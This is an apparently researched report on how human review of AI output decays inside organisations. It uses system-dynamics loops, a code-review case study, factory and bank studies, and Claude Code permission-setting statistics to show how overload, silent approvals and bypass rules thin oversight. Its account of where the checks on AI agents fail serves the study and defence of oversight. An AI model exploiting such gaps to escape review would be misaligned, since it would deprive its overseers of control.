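# Feedback loops that erode human oversight of AI inside organisations over time

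## Human review of AI output and the language of feedback loops

Human oversight of AI means that people check what an AI system produces or proposes, and correct or stop it where necessary. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues surveyed 86 deployed agent systems (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) and found that 74% relied primarily on human evaluation. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

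Human review of AI output can work in its first month and fail in its twentieth. Even if the reviewers and the written procedure stay the same, the reviewers may start to read faster and reject less without anyone telling them to. One family of explanations involves feedback loops. For example, hurried review lets mistakes through, the mistakes create extra work, and the extra work makes the next review more hurried. Researchers in system dynamics, a method for simulating how organisations and other systems change over time, have studied such loops in factories, banks and engineering departments, and their vocabulary fits the review of AI output well.

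### What people review

Review here means that a person checks an AI output or action and can reject or change it. Software developers do a great deal of it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes how a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can read a codebase, edit files and run commands. A developer then reads the proposed change and accepts it or sends it back. Agents also stop mid-task to ask permission for their next step. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that the user who wants the task finished is typically also the overseer who answers these requests.

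Other reviewers decide individual cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that marks suspected bleeds on head scans and gives each a probability. A radiologist can override the tool for a given patient, and a senior radiologist audits the decisions. Review in hiring works similarly.

Documents such as patent applications, court filings and scientific papers are harder to check than they look. Someone reading a thermometer already knows that the reading will be a temperature, but a reader of AI-written text first has to work out whether a passage is a factual report, an inference, an opinion or a calculation, because each needs a different test. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) counts this sorting as extra work that does not shrink as the AI becomes more accurate.

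Output volume (V) is the number of outputs that need review in a week. It depends on more than the AI's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### What a review needs

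A signed approval is weak evidence of oversight. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation assigns to particular people, and they judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Their preconditions, and those in other recent work, can be summarised as time, skill, information and the authority to refuse.

Time is the easiest to measure. When patent examiners are promoted and given fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are on average less likely to be valid. Naito cites this finding to support the general claim that review is substantive only while the number of items, multiplied by the time each one requires, stays within the reviewers' available time. Naito calls this an uncalibrated hypothesis. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but nobody has established in general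 how much time a proper review requires.

The detection rate (d) is the share of faulty outputs that review catches. More time can raise it only as far as the reviewer's skill (S), which is the detection rate the reviewer would reach with unlimited time. For example, a radiologist who has all afternoon to read one scan will still miss signs they never learned to recognise.

Reviewers often have to produce the information they need. In a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, also cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, participants were confident even as they missed silent defects. They had run generic checks instead of generating evidence that would have exposed the defects. Agents make review harder because the relevant facts are scattered across plans, tool calls and intermediate results. Mitchell and colleagues note that even a simple question, such as why an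 agent chose a certain tool, can be impossible to answer in practice.

A reviewer's authority depends on both formal powers and the practical freedom to use them. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to stop an agent, revoke its access and roll back what it did, since otherwise people "can approve but cannot meaningfully intervene". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reviewers measured on throughput should face no career penalty for overriding the AI. Without that protection, a claims handler who may refuse any recommendation, but whose bonus depends on cases closed per day, can lose money by refusing.

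An organisation can meet all four conditions when a system goes live and no longer meet most of them a year later, even though the procedure has not changed.

### Thin, reduced and decayed review

Suppose an auditor finds from a review team's records that reviewers approve nearly everything within a minute or two and rarely write a comment. At least three different histories could have produced those records.

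The review may have been weak from the start. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control", in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. When they tested their documentation template on a hiring system, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them. If reviewers lack the means to prevent harm, their detection rate is poor from the first week rather than declining over time, and the remedy is to redesign the job.

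Or managers may have reduced the review on purpose. Reid and colleagues recommend a version of this in which automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and people handle those that are irreversible, novel or high in impact. Practitioners also speak of moving a person from "in the loop", where they approve each decision, to "on the loop", where they watch the system and step in on exceptions. Whether or not such a choice is wise, somebody made it at a particular time, presumably for a reason, and can reverse it.

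Decayed review was once adequate and became inadequate gradually, without anyone deciding that it should. Reid and colleagues call a closely related failure "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more than their overseers can scrutinise and the scrutiny becomes superficial. They note that this can be under way long before any particular failure gets through. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates approval of every decision as the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and says it likewise degrades into rubber-stamping when throughput is high.

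A snapshot of the records cannot distinguish thin, reduced and decayed review, but a series over time does better. Review that was always thin gives a flat line, review that was reduced by a decision gives a step at that date, and review that decayed gives a slope. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, or for reviewers who disagree with the agent less often over time. Neither sign is conclusive, because the AI may have improved, leaving reviewers less to refuse.

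The usual management figures make this ambiguity worse. Let the error rate (p) be the share of AI outputs that contain an error. Reviewers then catch V × p × d errors a week and approve V × p × (1 − d) faulty outputs, which are called escaped errors. Naito observes that institutions see and respond to only the caught errors. If d falls, reviewers catch fewer errors, and on a monthly chart this looks exactly as it would if the AI had improved. To tell the two apart, an organisation has to know d independently of p. Reid and colleagues propose planting known errors among the outputs and comparing what reviewers catch under their normal load with what a careful evaluation finds given enough time. One such test measures the gap between what reviewers catch in practice and what they are able to catch, but an organisation has to repeat the test to see whether review is getting worse.

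### A team with a backlog

System dynamics began with a puzzle about staffing. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, Jay Forrester recalls talking with people from General Electric after he joined MIT's new management school in 1956. Their household appliance factories would run around the clock for a time, then within a few years half the workers would be laid off, and nobody at the company could explain why. Business cycles were an obvious but not entirely convincing explanation. Forrester, an engineer who had spent the Second World War working on feedback controls for radar antennas and gun mounts, asked how the company made its hiring and inventory decisions. He then ruled columns for inventories, employees and orders on a notebook page and worked out by hand, week by week, what those decision rules would produce. He found that employment could swing up and down even when incoming orders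 stayed constant, so the instability came from inside the firm.

The same bookkeeping works for a review team. A team might have 200 reviewer hours (H) a week to review 400 outputs and repair past mistakes. When there is nothing to repair, the review time per item (m) is 30 minutes, and the team can review all 400. If a proper review of these outputs also takes 30 minutes, the team is exactly at the limit of Naito's constraint.

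If the AI now produces 440 outputs a week and the team still reviews 400, the backlog grows by 40 a week and reaches 400 after ten weeks. The backlog is a stock, a quantity that builds up or drains over time. The rates at which outputs arrive and the team finishes reviews are flows, which fill and drain the stock. Sterman (2001), in *System Dynamics Modeling*, illustrates this with a bathtub, with water as the stock and the tap and drain as the flows. The idea is simple, but people apply it badly. When researchers gave graduate students at an elite business school a graph of the two flows and asked them to draw the water level, the average score was 46%.

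A stock can stay high after its inflow falls, which people often overlook. If volume drops back to 400 in the eleventh week, arrivals and completions are equal again, so the backlog stays at 400 and every new output waits a week for review. *Modeling the dynamics of complex systems*, a paper from a symposium on animal nutrition, calls this property inertia and memory, meaning that a stock changes only through its flows, so it usually changes gradually. The paper counts trust as a stock, alongside backlogs and workforces. Reviewer skill is also a stock. It takes years to build and declines too slowly for the loss to stand out in any single week.

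If the reviewers respond to pressure to clear the queue by cutting each review to 25 minutes, they finish 480 a week and clear the backlog in five weeks. Anyone watching the queue would call that a success. This is a balancing loop, a circle of causes that counteracts a change. The growing backlog created pressure to review faster, and faster reviews brought the backlog down again.

In those five weeks, however, the reviewers gave 2,400 outputs less time than they needed. Some of the errors they missed will come to light, though perhaps not for months. This time between a cause and its effect is called a delay, and Sterman reports that people commonly ignore delays even when told how long they are. Repairing the errors takes time from the same 200 hours a week. If repairs take 20 hours, the team has 180 left, enough for 360 reviews at 30 minutes each. With an ordinary 400 outputs coming in,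 the backlog grows by 40 a week, as fast as it did during the surge. If the reviewers hurry again, they create a reinforcing loop, a circle of causes that amplifies a change.

### Reading the signs

Modellers draw such structures as causal loop diagrams, with words for the quantities, arrows from causes to effects, and a plus or minus sign at the head of each arrow. A plus means that a rise in the cause makes the effect higher than it would otherwise have been, and a fall makes it lower. A minus means the reverse. The review team's diagram has eight arrows.

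| Arrow | Sign | In the team |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog → pressure to hurry | + | A longer queue brings more reminders |
| Pressure to hurry → minutes per review | − | Reviewers go from 30 minutes to 25 |
| Minutes per review → reviews finished | − | Shorter reviews, more of them |
| Reviews finished → backlog | − | Finished items leave the queue |
| Minutes per review → escaped errors | − | Less time, more misses |
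| Escaped errors → repair hours | + | After a delay of weeks or months |
| Repair hours → hours left for review | − | Both come out of the same 200 |
| Hours left for review → reviews finished | + | Fewer hours, fewer reviews |

The first four arrows form the balancing loop, marked B in a diagram. The reinforcing loop, marked R, starts with the first two of these arrows, then runs through escaped errors and repair and returns to the backlog. *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams* (Sterman, 2001) gives a fast way and a right way to tell them apart. The fast way is to count the minus signs. A balancing loop has an odd number (here three) and a reinforcing loop has an even number (here four). Because it is easy to miscount or mislabel, the right way is to pick one quantity, imagine a small change in it and follow the effects around the loop to see whether they oppose the change or add to it.

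Two more of Sterman's rules are useful here. First, an arrow that seems to need both signs probably combines two paths. Longer reviews, for example, make the backlog larger this week because the team finishes fewer of them, but may make it smaller next season because there is less to repair. A single arrow cannot show both effects. Second, every arrow must stand for a cause, because a correlation can break down when circumstances change. If reviewers refuse less output after a new AI model arrives, that alone does not justify an arrow from the model's quality to the refusals, because the reviewers may have had less time.

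Balancing loops also have goals, and it is useful to write them down. The goal of the team's loop is a short queue. Nothing in that loop responds to the detection rate, so it can keep the queue short while review gets worse.

A person can work out roughly what will happen with two feedback loops, but intuition generally fails when there are several running at different speeds. Modellers then turn to simulation, which Sterman regards as a way to experiment and learn, not to predict the future.

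Five processes can wear down a team that reviews AI output. As output rises, reviewers spend less time on each item. Work-arounds, which depart from the prescribed procedure to get the day's work done, hide the shortage of reviewers from the managers who could fix it. Reviewers pay less attention after long runs of uneventful approvals, an effect psychologists call habituation. Pressure to produce displaces the practice that keeps reviewers skilled, which is known as a capability trap. Finally, missed errors create repair work that takes hours from review, until the load reaches a tipping point beyond which the team can no longer recover by itself.

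## How rising AI output shortens the time spent on each review

In symbols, Naito's condition for substantive review is

V × minutes needed per item ≤ 60 × H

A team with 200 hours a week for reviews can review at most 400 outputs for 30 minutes each. If the AI then produces 800 a week and the team still reviews them all, the average review has to fall to 15 minutes, even if nobody orders shorter reviews.

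### Past the limit

The team could also keep each review at 30 minutes and either let the remaining outputs wait or release them unread. To compare these options with hurrying, suppose that one output in ten contains an error (p = 0.1), and that a reviewer detects 85.5% of faulty outputs in 30 minutes and 70% in 15. These assumed detection rates reflect the plausible idea that reviewers find the obvious errors in the first minutes and fewer errors after that.

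| Weekly output and response | Outputs reviewed | Errors caught | Faulty outputs released | Change in backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400, at 30 minutes each | 400 | 34 | 6 | none |
| 800, half of them wait | 400 | 34 | 6 | +400 a week |
| 800, half go out unread | 400 | 34 | 46 | none |
| 800, at 15 minutes each | 800 | 56 | 24 | none |

On these numbers, hurrying makes sense in any single week. The team catches 22 more errors than it would by reading half the outputs carefully, and nobody has to wait. A reviewer who speeds up under such a load isn't necessarily lazy or careless.

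Releasing some outputs unread can work better than hurrying through all of them, but only if the team can tell in advance which ones are safe. With the same 80 errors among 800 outputs, the unread half would need an error rate below about 3.6%. Sorting outputs that accurately without reading them may be difficult.

When output doubles and reviews get shorter, the number of errors that reviewers miss rises from about 6 to 24 a week. Doubling the output would have raised it to about 12 even with full reviews, and the shorter reviews account for the other 12.

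A manager who counts caught errors can miss the decline in review quality. The AI makes errors at the same rate as before, and the reviewers catch a smaller share of them. But because they review more outputs, the number of caught errors rises from 34 to 56, which makes the reviewers look more productive. The number caught per hundred outputs falls from 8.6 to 7, which makes the AI look as if it has improved. Among approved outputs, the faulty share doubles from 1.6% to 3.2%, but the manager can't calculate that figure without knowing about the errors nobody caught. With full reviews, the team would have caught 68 errors, 12 more than it did.

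How soon a team reaches the limit depends mostly on how fast its load grows. Naito shows that if the load grows by a fraction g each year and capacity stays constant, a team whose capacity is s times its present load reaches the limit after ln(s) / ln(1 + g) years. A team with 50% more capacity than it needs (s = 1.5) reaches it in about a year and a half if the load grows 30% a year, and in seven months if the load doubles every year.

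Hiring only postpones the limit, because a load that grows by a percentage eventually exceeds capacity that grows by a fixed amount. If the team whose load grows 30% a year adds a tenth of its original capacity every year, it reaches the limit after about 2.3 years instead of 1.5. Even doubling capacity at once delays the limit by only 2.6 years.

Naito makes this argument about fields such as patent examination, where anyone can submit and the institution does not control the volume. A company can in principle limit its own AI systems' output to what its staff have time to review, but its managers may be the ones increasing that output.

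### A shorter review becomes the normal review

A team that rushes its reviews during a surge may not return to 30 minutes per review when the surge ends, so the damage may outlast those few weeks. The best evidence that haste persists comes from a study of a consumer lending centre at a major British bank. *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime* (Oliva and Sterman, 2001) used interviews, observation and archival records to build a simulation model of the centre and estimate its parameters.

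Lending work resembles the review of AI output in that staff cannot do it in advance for a busy week, and its quality is hard to see from outside. It also takes a lot of labour, so the number of staff and their hours limit how much they can do. When orders exceeded what lending staff could handle at their usual pace, they could work overtime or spend less time on each order. Both responses kept the backlog down, but spending less time per order also lowered the quality of the service.

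Oliva and Sterman modelled the time that staff believed an order deserved as a standard that could change. Under pressure, staff spent less time than this on each order, and the standard then fell towards the time they were actually spending. The estimates showed no corresponding rise when the pressure eased. In the calibrated model, temporary increases in demand therefore lowered service standards permanently and reduced revenue.

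The same mechanism can affect the review team. Suppose volume rises to 480 outputs a week for 13 weeks, leaving reviewers 25 minutes for each. Each week, their idea of a proper review moves a tenth of the way towards the time they actually spend. (This rate is invented for the example and does not come from the bank.) By the end of the surge, their standard has fallen from 30 minutes to about 26. Volume then returns to 400, and the team again has enough time for 30-minute reviews. But at about 26 minutes each, the week's reviews take only about 175 hours, and the other 25 hours look like spare capacity.

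If the standard rose as readily as it fell, it would return to about 29 minutes after another 13 weeks. If it only falls, it will still be at 26 minutes when the next surge starts. Managers who see the 25 hours as slack may also assign them to another project, leaving even reviewers who remember the longer review without time to do it. The apparent slack is also one reason managers do not add staff.

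The bank study is strong evidence that a standard can fall in this way, since the researchers estimated the adjustment instead of assuming it. It is weaker evidence about how permanent such a fall usually is, because it covers one organisation and researchers can observe recovery only if their records include quiet periods long enough for it to happen. Lending orders are also more alike than AI outputs, which may make it easier for workers to get into the habit of spending less time on each one.

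### A company sets out to double its output

The most detailed record of review under rising AI output comes from a customer-support software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months. The company measured progress by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product.

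*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's code history and its logs of AI tool use, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Conditions for AI use were unusually good because the company paid for commercial coding tools and did not limit how much anyone used them.

Because developers had started using these tools in different months, the researchers were able to compare each developer's monthly output before and after starting, then subtract the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. This design, called staggered difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected everyone at once, such as a holiday or the target itself. The main analysis used the 564 developers with at least three active months, 113 of whom never adopted the tools, according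 to the logs.

A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept rising with use, to roughly 1.5 times its earlier level. Company-wide output per active developer reached 2.09 times its early-2025 level in April 2026, the tenth month after the email. The researchers could not tell how much of the difference between 1.5 and 2.09 was also due to AI. Other estimation methods gave smaller but still positive effects for adoption.

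The study has no comparison group for review, because AI review bots (programs that comment on pull requests automatically) spread across the whole company at about the same time. Its review figures only compare the company before and after the bots spread.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
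| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing grew 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before. Silent approvals did not rise as a share of all pull requests, because the share that no person reviewed also grew.

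The number of pull requests with no human review grew much faster than their share of the total. If the share rose from 11% to 32% while total volume tripled, the number grew about ninefold. By the same rough calculation, the number with a written human comment grew by about two thirds, which was much too little to keep up with the volume.

Across the whole queue, the slowest tenth of pull requests took more than about 66 hours from first commit (the first saved piece of work) to merging at the worst point in 2025. That figure fell in early 2026, so a manager watching only the overall queue would have thought the problem had solved itself. But among pull requests that received a written human comment, the figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by letting work bypass review with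 written human comments, rather than by reviewing faster.

Some of this was deliberate. Late in the period, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which is reduced review in the sense used earlier. The growth of silent approvals looks more like decay, because it happened in reviews that people were still doing.

Reviewers most likely spent less time on each pull request, but the study does not establish this because it did not measure review time. A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, and developers whose tools write most of their code may have more hours to spend on review. To keep the time per review constant, though, they would have needed to double those hours, and the changes were also getting larger. The developers were active on only about one more day a month, up from 14.1 days to 15.2.

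### What the flat quality figures can show

He and colleagues looked in two ways for evidence that thinner review let more bad code into the product, and found none. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) declined slightly. In the 7 and 14 days after merging a pull request that the company had labelled as AI-authored, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than to open a new feature there.

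This is useful evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If AI-written code had been breaking the product every week, someone would have had to revert it, and those reverts should have appeared in the data. The AI review bots may have caught much of what people no longer looked for, or the earlier human reviews may not have been catching many serious errors. Either explanation would support the company's decision to automate, and the data cannot rule them out.

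The figures are much less informative about a gradual rise in escaped errors. A revert happens only when someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change rather than repair it. In the worked example, the faulty share of approved outputs doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%. If one escaped error in ten led to a revert, reverts would rise from about 0.16% to 0.32% of approved outputs. A rise that small could easily go unnoticed among reverts made for other reasons, or be offset if developers used AI mainly for safer changes.

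The number of problems can also grow when their share of pull requests does not. At the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, reverts per developer were an estimated 40% higher than before, while pull requests were 80% higher, so the rate of reverts was lower.

One contrary result is that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole. Developers might have been using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they might have been fixing new ones. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, which might have shown which it was, and their check on follow-up fixes covered only those made by the same author within two weeks.

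Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites less reassuring data from March 2026, covering 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. The data come from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work. As teams moved from low to high AI use, the ratio of incidents to pull requests rose by 243%, and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31%. These figures make it harder to treat flat revert rates as typical, but they do not overturn the result from the single company, because teams that adopt AI heavily may differ from others in many ways and Faros AI has a commercial interest in the subject.

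### Whether AI-written code takes longer to review

So far, the time needed to review each item has stayed at 30 minutes while the volume rose. If AI-written work also takes longer to check, the team reaches its limit at a lower volume. At 36 minutes per item, the team with 200 hours can review only 333 items a week, so it would be overloaded at its original volume of 400.

Developers often report that AI has added to their review work. In a poll of 700 developers and managers in five countries, reported by Computer Weekly, 81% said they now spend more time reviewing AI-generated code, which could mean longer reviews or just more of them. The software company Sonar asked more than 1,100 developers about the effort of reviewing code, and 38% said AI code takes more effort to review than code from human colleagues. Sonar sells code-checking tools, so it benefits from this finding. In the same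 survey, ITPro reports, 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but is not reliable, which may help explain the extra effort.

Some of the extra checking happens before a colleague sees the code. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions*, from Google's research programme on software delivery, describes developers who save time on writing and then spend it auditing the output, which one of them called "babysitting the AI".

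Records of how long a pull request stays open measure elapsed time, not attention. A change can wait for two days and then be read for four minutes. The most dramatic figure in the Faros AI data, a 441% rise in median review duration, could therefore come entirely from reviewers being busy with other things. A more careful study by He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-labelled ones were just as likely to get a human review, took about 20% longer from first human review to merging, and drew about 9% more human comments.

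That comparison also helps to explain why scrutiny declined at the company. AI-labelled changes received slightly more scrutiny than others in the same month, whereas they should have received less if reviewers had simply trusted the AI too much. The decline over time is easier to explain by the total review load, which affected every pull request, whether a person or an AI wrote it. However, the label was not assigned at random, and the labelled changes may have been harder in ways that size does not capture.

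The fullest account of how reviewers have changed their habits comes from 239 practitioners in 31 countries, whose answers appear in two papers. One of these, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), reports that 77.8% said more pull requests needed review since AI-authored ones had become common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. Many had started to protect their time. Two thirds wanted automated tests to pass before they reviewed an AI-authored change, and 13.4% said they now reviewed such changes last.

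*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compares how the same people review human and AI work. About 61% said they require more evidence before approving AI-authored changes. Of the 225 who answered an open question about this, 70% described approval as harder, and about a quarter of those mentioned large scope, volume or overload. The most common complaint was that AI-written code misses the project's context, which the reviewer then has to supply.

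Respondents also ranked review activities by the time they took. For AI-authored changes, running the code moved up the ranking and reading the author's description moved down. Rankings measure only relative time, so they cannot establish whether the total increased. On average, respondents used about as many methods to check difficult logic in AI-authored changes as in human work, but they were nearly twice as likely to rewrite part of the logic themselves (20.5% against 11.1%), which is presumably slow.

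In one survey question, the researchers asked what reviewers do when part of a change is probably fine but they cannot verify it in the time available. For human work, 19.4% said they would block the change until the doubt was resolved, compared with 43.9% for AI work. This is hard to reconcile with the doubling of the median reviewer's silent approvals at one company. One explanation is that people describe their intentions in a survey, while logs record what they do when busy. Another is that the two groups faced different pressures. The researchers recruited many respondents through open-source projects, where a maintainer can often leave an unwelcome change waiting, whereas the company's engineers were working towards a public target for merged pull requests.

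Reviewers' ability to catch errors may depend more on the size of a change than on who wrote it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision, varying its complexity and whether it was labelled as human- or AI-written. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. At the company that set out to double its output, the median pull request grew by about three quarters while each reviewer's share of pull requests doubled. Reviewers therefore had less time for each pull request, even though each probably needed more.

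## How work-arounds hide a shortage of reviewers

At the company that set out to double its output, the longest waits for review were getting shorter by early 2026 even though each reviewer's load had doubled. Shorter waits can hide a shortage of reviewers, which should in principle correct itself when managers notice unreviewed work piling up and assign more people to it.

Managers may not notice a shortage of reviewers because their staff have found ways to work around it. In AI review, staff might approve work without comment when the procedure requires a real review, change a setting so that an agent stops asking for permission, or let one AI approve another's work. The most detailed account of how work-arounds affect an organisation comes from an engine plant in the early 2000s.

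### An engineer skips the meeting

Morrison (2009), in *The Problem with Workarounds is that They Work*, describes 20 months of fieldwork, including about 100 days on site and more than 200 hours of recorded meetings and interviews, at a plant that made and assembled engines for an American manufacturer of recreational vehicles. The plant was adopting lean manufacturing, an approach associated with Toyota in which production workers suggest improvements and help to carry them out. In a pilot group, scrap fell and the share of finished parts that met their stock targets rose from 70% to 94%. Several months later, the group had abandoned some of the new practices and its performance had declined.

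The workers' ideas created tasks for other people, mainly engineers and maintenance staff, who were already busy. Getting lines painted on the floor took a month. The prescribed method was also slow, because engineers were supposed to work out each change with the operators. To decide where a new machine should stand, an engineer might have to consult three to five operators on different shifts, each with a different opinion. Engineers often drew the layout alone and asked the operators to sign it, because this was much quicker.

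Morrison's diagram of the plant begins with the gap between how fast work should get done and how fast it does. The gap puts pressure on managers to assign more people, which would close it (loop B1), and on employees to close it themselves with a work-around (loop B2). Both are balancing loops, but B2 is much faster. Managers have to notice the need, agree to act, find people with the right skills and release them from other duties, while an engineer can skip a meeting the same afternoon. The work-around therefore closes most of the gap before managers respond, which gives them less reason to do so.

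Suppose the review team with 200 hours a week receives 480 outputs a week that need 30 minutes each. The team is 40 hours short, or about one full-time reviewer. Suppose also that managers start looking for another reviewer once the queue reaches 400 outputs. If the reviewers follow the procedure, the queue grows by 80 a week and reaches 400 in five weeks. If they approve 40 outputs a week unread, it takes ten weeks. If they approve 80 a week unread, the queue never grows and managers don't look for another reviewer.

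If one output in ten is faulty and a 30-minute review catches 85.5% of the faulty ones, the rates used earlier, a fully staffed team would approve about 7 faulty outputs a week. The team that approves 80 outputs unread would approve about 14 faulty ones, but managers would see an empty queue in both cases.

### What the slow method was for

The work-around at the plant had a less visible drawback. When engineers worked with the operators, the operators learned how the production process worked and had better ideas later, and both groups got faster at working together. Engineers who worked alone finished the task, but none of this learning took place. The prescribed method therefore stayed slow, which made the work-around more attractive the next time and created a reinforcing loop (R3).

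Morrison had already simulated a version of these loops in *You Can't Get There From Here* (2003). When the simulated plant received 15 new ideas at once and no extra staff time, its performance got worse for an extended period. When it received 60 ideas and a matching amount of staff time over ten weeks, performance rose and then sank back, as it had in the real plant. Only a larger but still temporary addition of staff time led to lasting improvement.

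If real organisations behave like this, the visible backlog is a poor guide to how many people they need. Managers who add just enough staff to clear it may have enough people for the tasks but not for the learning that the work-around displaced. The simulation shows only that these loops can produce the pattern Morrison observed, and other causes might produce it too. *The problem with workarounds is that they work* (2015), a later journal article from the same fieldwork, uses a formal model to explain why shortages persist. It describes work-arounds as both solving problems for front-line staff and hiding the underlying weakness.

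### The missing slide

Good results also made the staff less likely to ask for help. Morrison draws this as a loop in which fewer requests put less pressure on managers to assign people (B4). Pride in having coped reduces requests further (B5), and over time so does a culture that admires people who do more with less (B6).

For example, several months into the programme, seven production workers from the pilot group showed the plant's managers 23 slides of photographs, charts and savings. The need for more support staff took up one bullet point and less than two minutes of a half-hour session. The managers were so impressed that they arranged for the group to present to three other audiences, including the division's senior executives. By then there were 42 slides. The one about staffing was gone, and a new one showed an email from the group's main customer praising its work.

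*Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of hospital research, similarly reports that nurses who run into an obstacle may turn to colleagues they are close to instead of the people best equipped to fix it, because they want to protect their reputation for competence.

Workers had told managers at the engine plant about the shortage many times. One production manager told Morrison that the plant could have made a case for borrowing capable people from another facility, and another thought that no plant would ever have enough staff for everything its workers wanted. The work-arounds seem to have made a known shortage look tolerable, which is a weaker effect than hiding it completely. Morrison studied one pilot group in one plant, and had no comparison group whose managers saw the work go undone.

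### From engines to AI output

Morrison did not study AI, so it is an inference that the same loops operate in AI review. The likely counterparts are as follows.

| Loop | In the engine plant | Likely counterpart in AI review |
|---|---|---|
| B1, more staff | Managers reassign engineers | Managers hire and train reviewers |
| B2, work-around | Engineers plan changes without the operators | Reviewers approve silently or stop the agent from asking |
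| R3, lost learning | Operators learn less, so joint work stays slow | Reviewers know the system less well, so proper review takes longer |
| B4, fewer requests | Good stock figures make help seem unnecessary | A short queue makes help seem unnecessary |
| B5, pride | The group presents its successes | The team reports how much AI output it handled |
| B6, culture | Staff expect one another to cope | A request for reviewers looks like a failure to adapt to AI |

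The evidence is strongest for B2, because the median reviewer's silent approvals doubled at the company with the productivity target, and many users of coding agents have switched off permission requests. R3 is plausible because reviewers say they have to supply the project context that AI-written code lacks, and people who stop reading the changes will gradually lose that context. The evidence for the loops through pride and culture comes from factories and hospitals.

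In one respect, a shortage may be harder to notice in AI review than it was at the engine plant. Workers waiting for lines on the plant floor could see that they were missing. A developer who submits a pull request is usually waiting only for approval, so if the reviewer approves it without reading it, the developer gets the approval sooner and has no reason to complain.

Each work-around distorts the records differently. A silent approval goes into the log as a completed review, so the reviewers appear to be getting more done. A blanket permission rule prevents the request from appearing at all, so output volume (V) seems to have fallen even though the agent is doing as much as before. If a reviewer asks a second AI whether a change is safe and approves it on that answer alone, the log will show a human approval although no person judged the change. If managers adopt automated approval openly,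 it counts as reduced review, not a work-around.

### Permission settings in Claude Code

The best figures on work-arounds in AI review come from Claude Code. In its manual mode, the agent asks the user before running most shell commands, which are text instructions that can, for example, install software or delete files. Users who tire of these prompts can write an "allow rule" that approves a type of command in advance, or start the agent in a bypass mode without prompts. They can also answer a prompt with "yes, don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, that approval lasts until the end of the session for file edits, but is permanent within the project directory for a shell command.

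Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the following figures, the first three of them for June 2026.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users with a hand-made allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
| – rule allows any shell command | 5% |
| – rule allows any program in a language such as Python | another 43% |
| Growth in the share with a hand-made rule | about 5 percentage points every five weeks |
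| Users who have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that start in bypass mode | 25% |

The 43% matters more than its label suggests, because a user who allows any Python program has in practice allowed almost anything, including deleting files and sending data over the internet. The 62% is harder to interpret because it combines people who switched off every prompt with people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command.

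Allow rules tend to accumulate because users add them when a prompt annoys them but have little reason to remove them. A working rule stops the prompts, so nothing reminds users that it exists. The share of users with a rule can therefore keep rising even if people are no busier or more impatient than before.

UpGuard (2026), a security company, found similar habits in 18,470 Claude Code settings files in public code repositories. 14.5% let the agent run any Python program and 22.2% let it delete files without asking. Only 1.1% contained a rule that forbade anything. These shares may be lower than Anthropic's because each file covers one project and a user can have many projects. Developers who publish their settings may also be unusual.

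Anthropic released its figures while promoting auto mode, which replaces the prompts with an AI classifier that checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The company therefore had a reason to present manual approval as a failure. This is not a good reason to doubt the counts, but the counts do not show why people changed their settings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that many users set up blanket rules "for convenience", which could describe an overloaded developer or one who was sensibly avoiding pointless interruptions.

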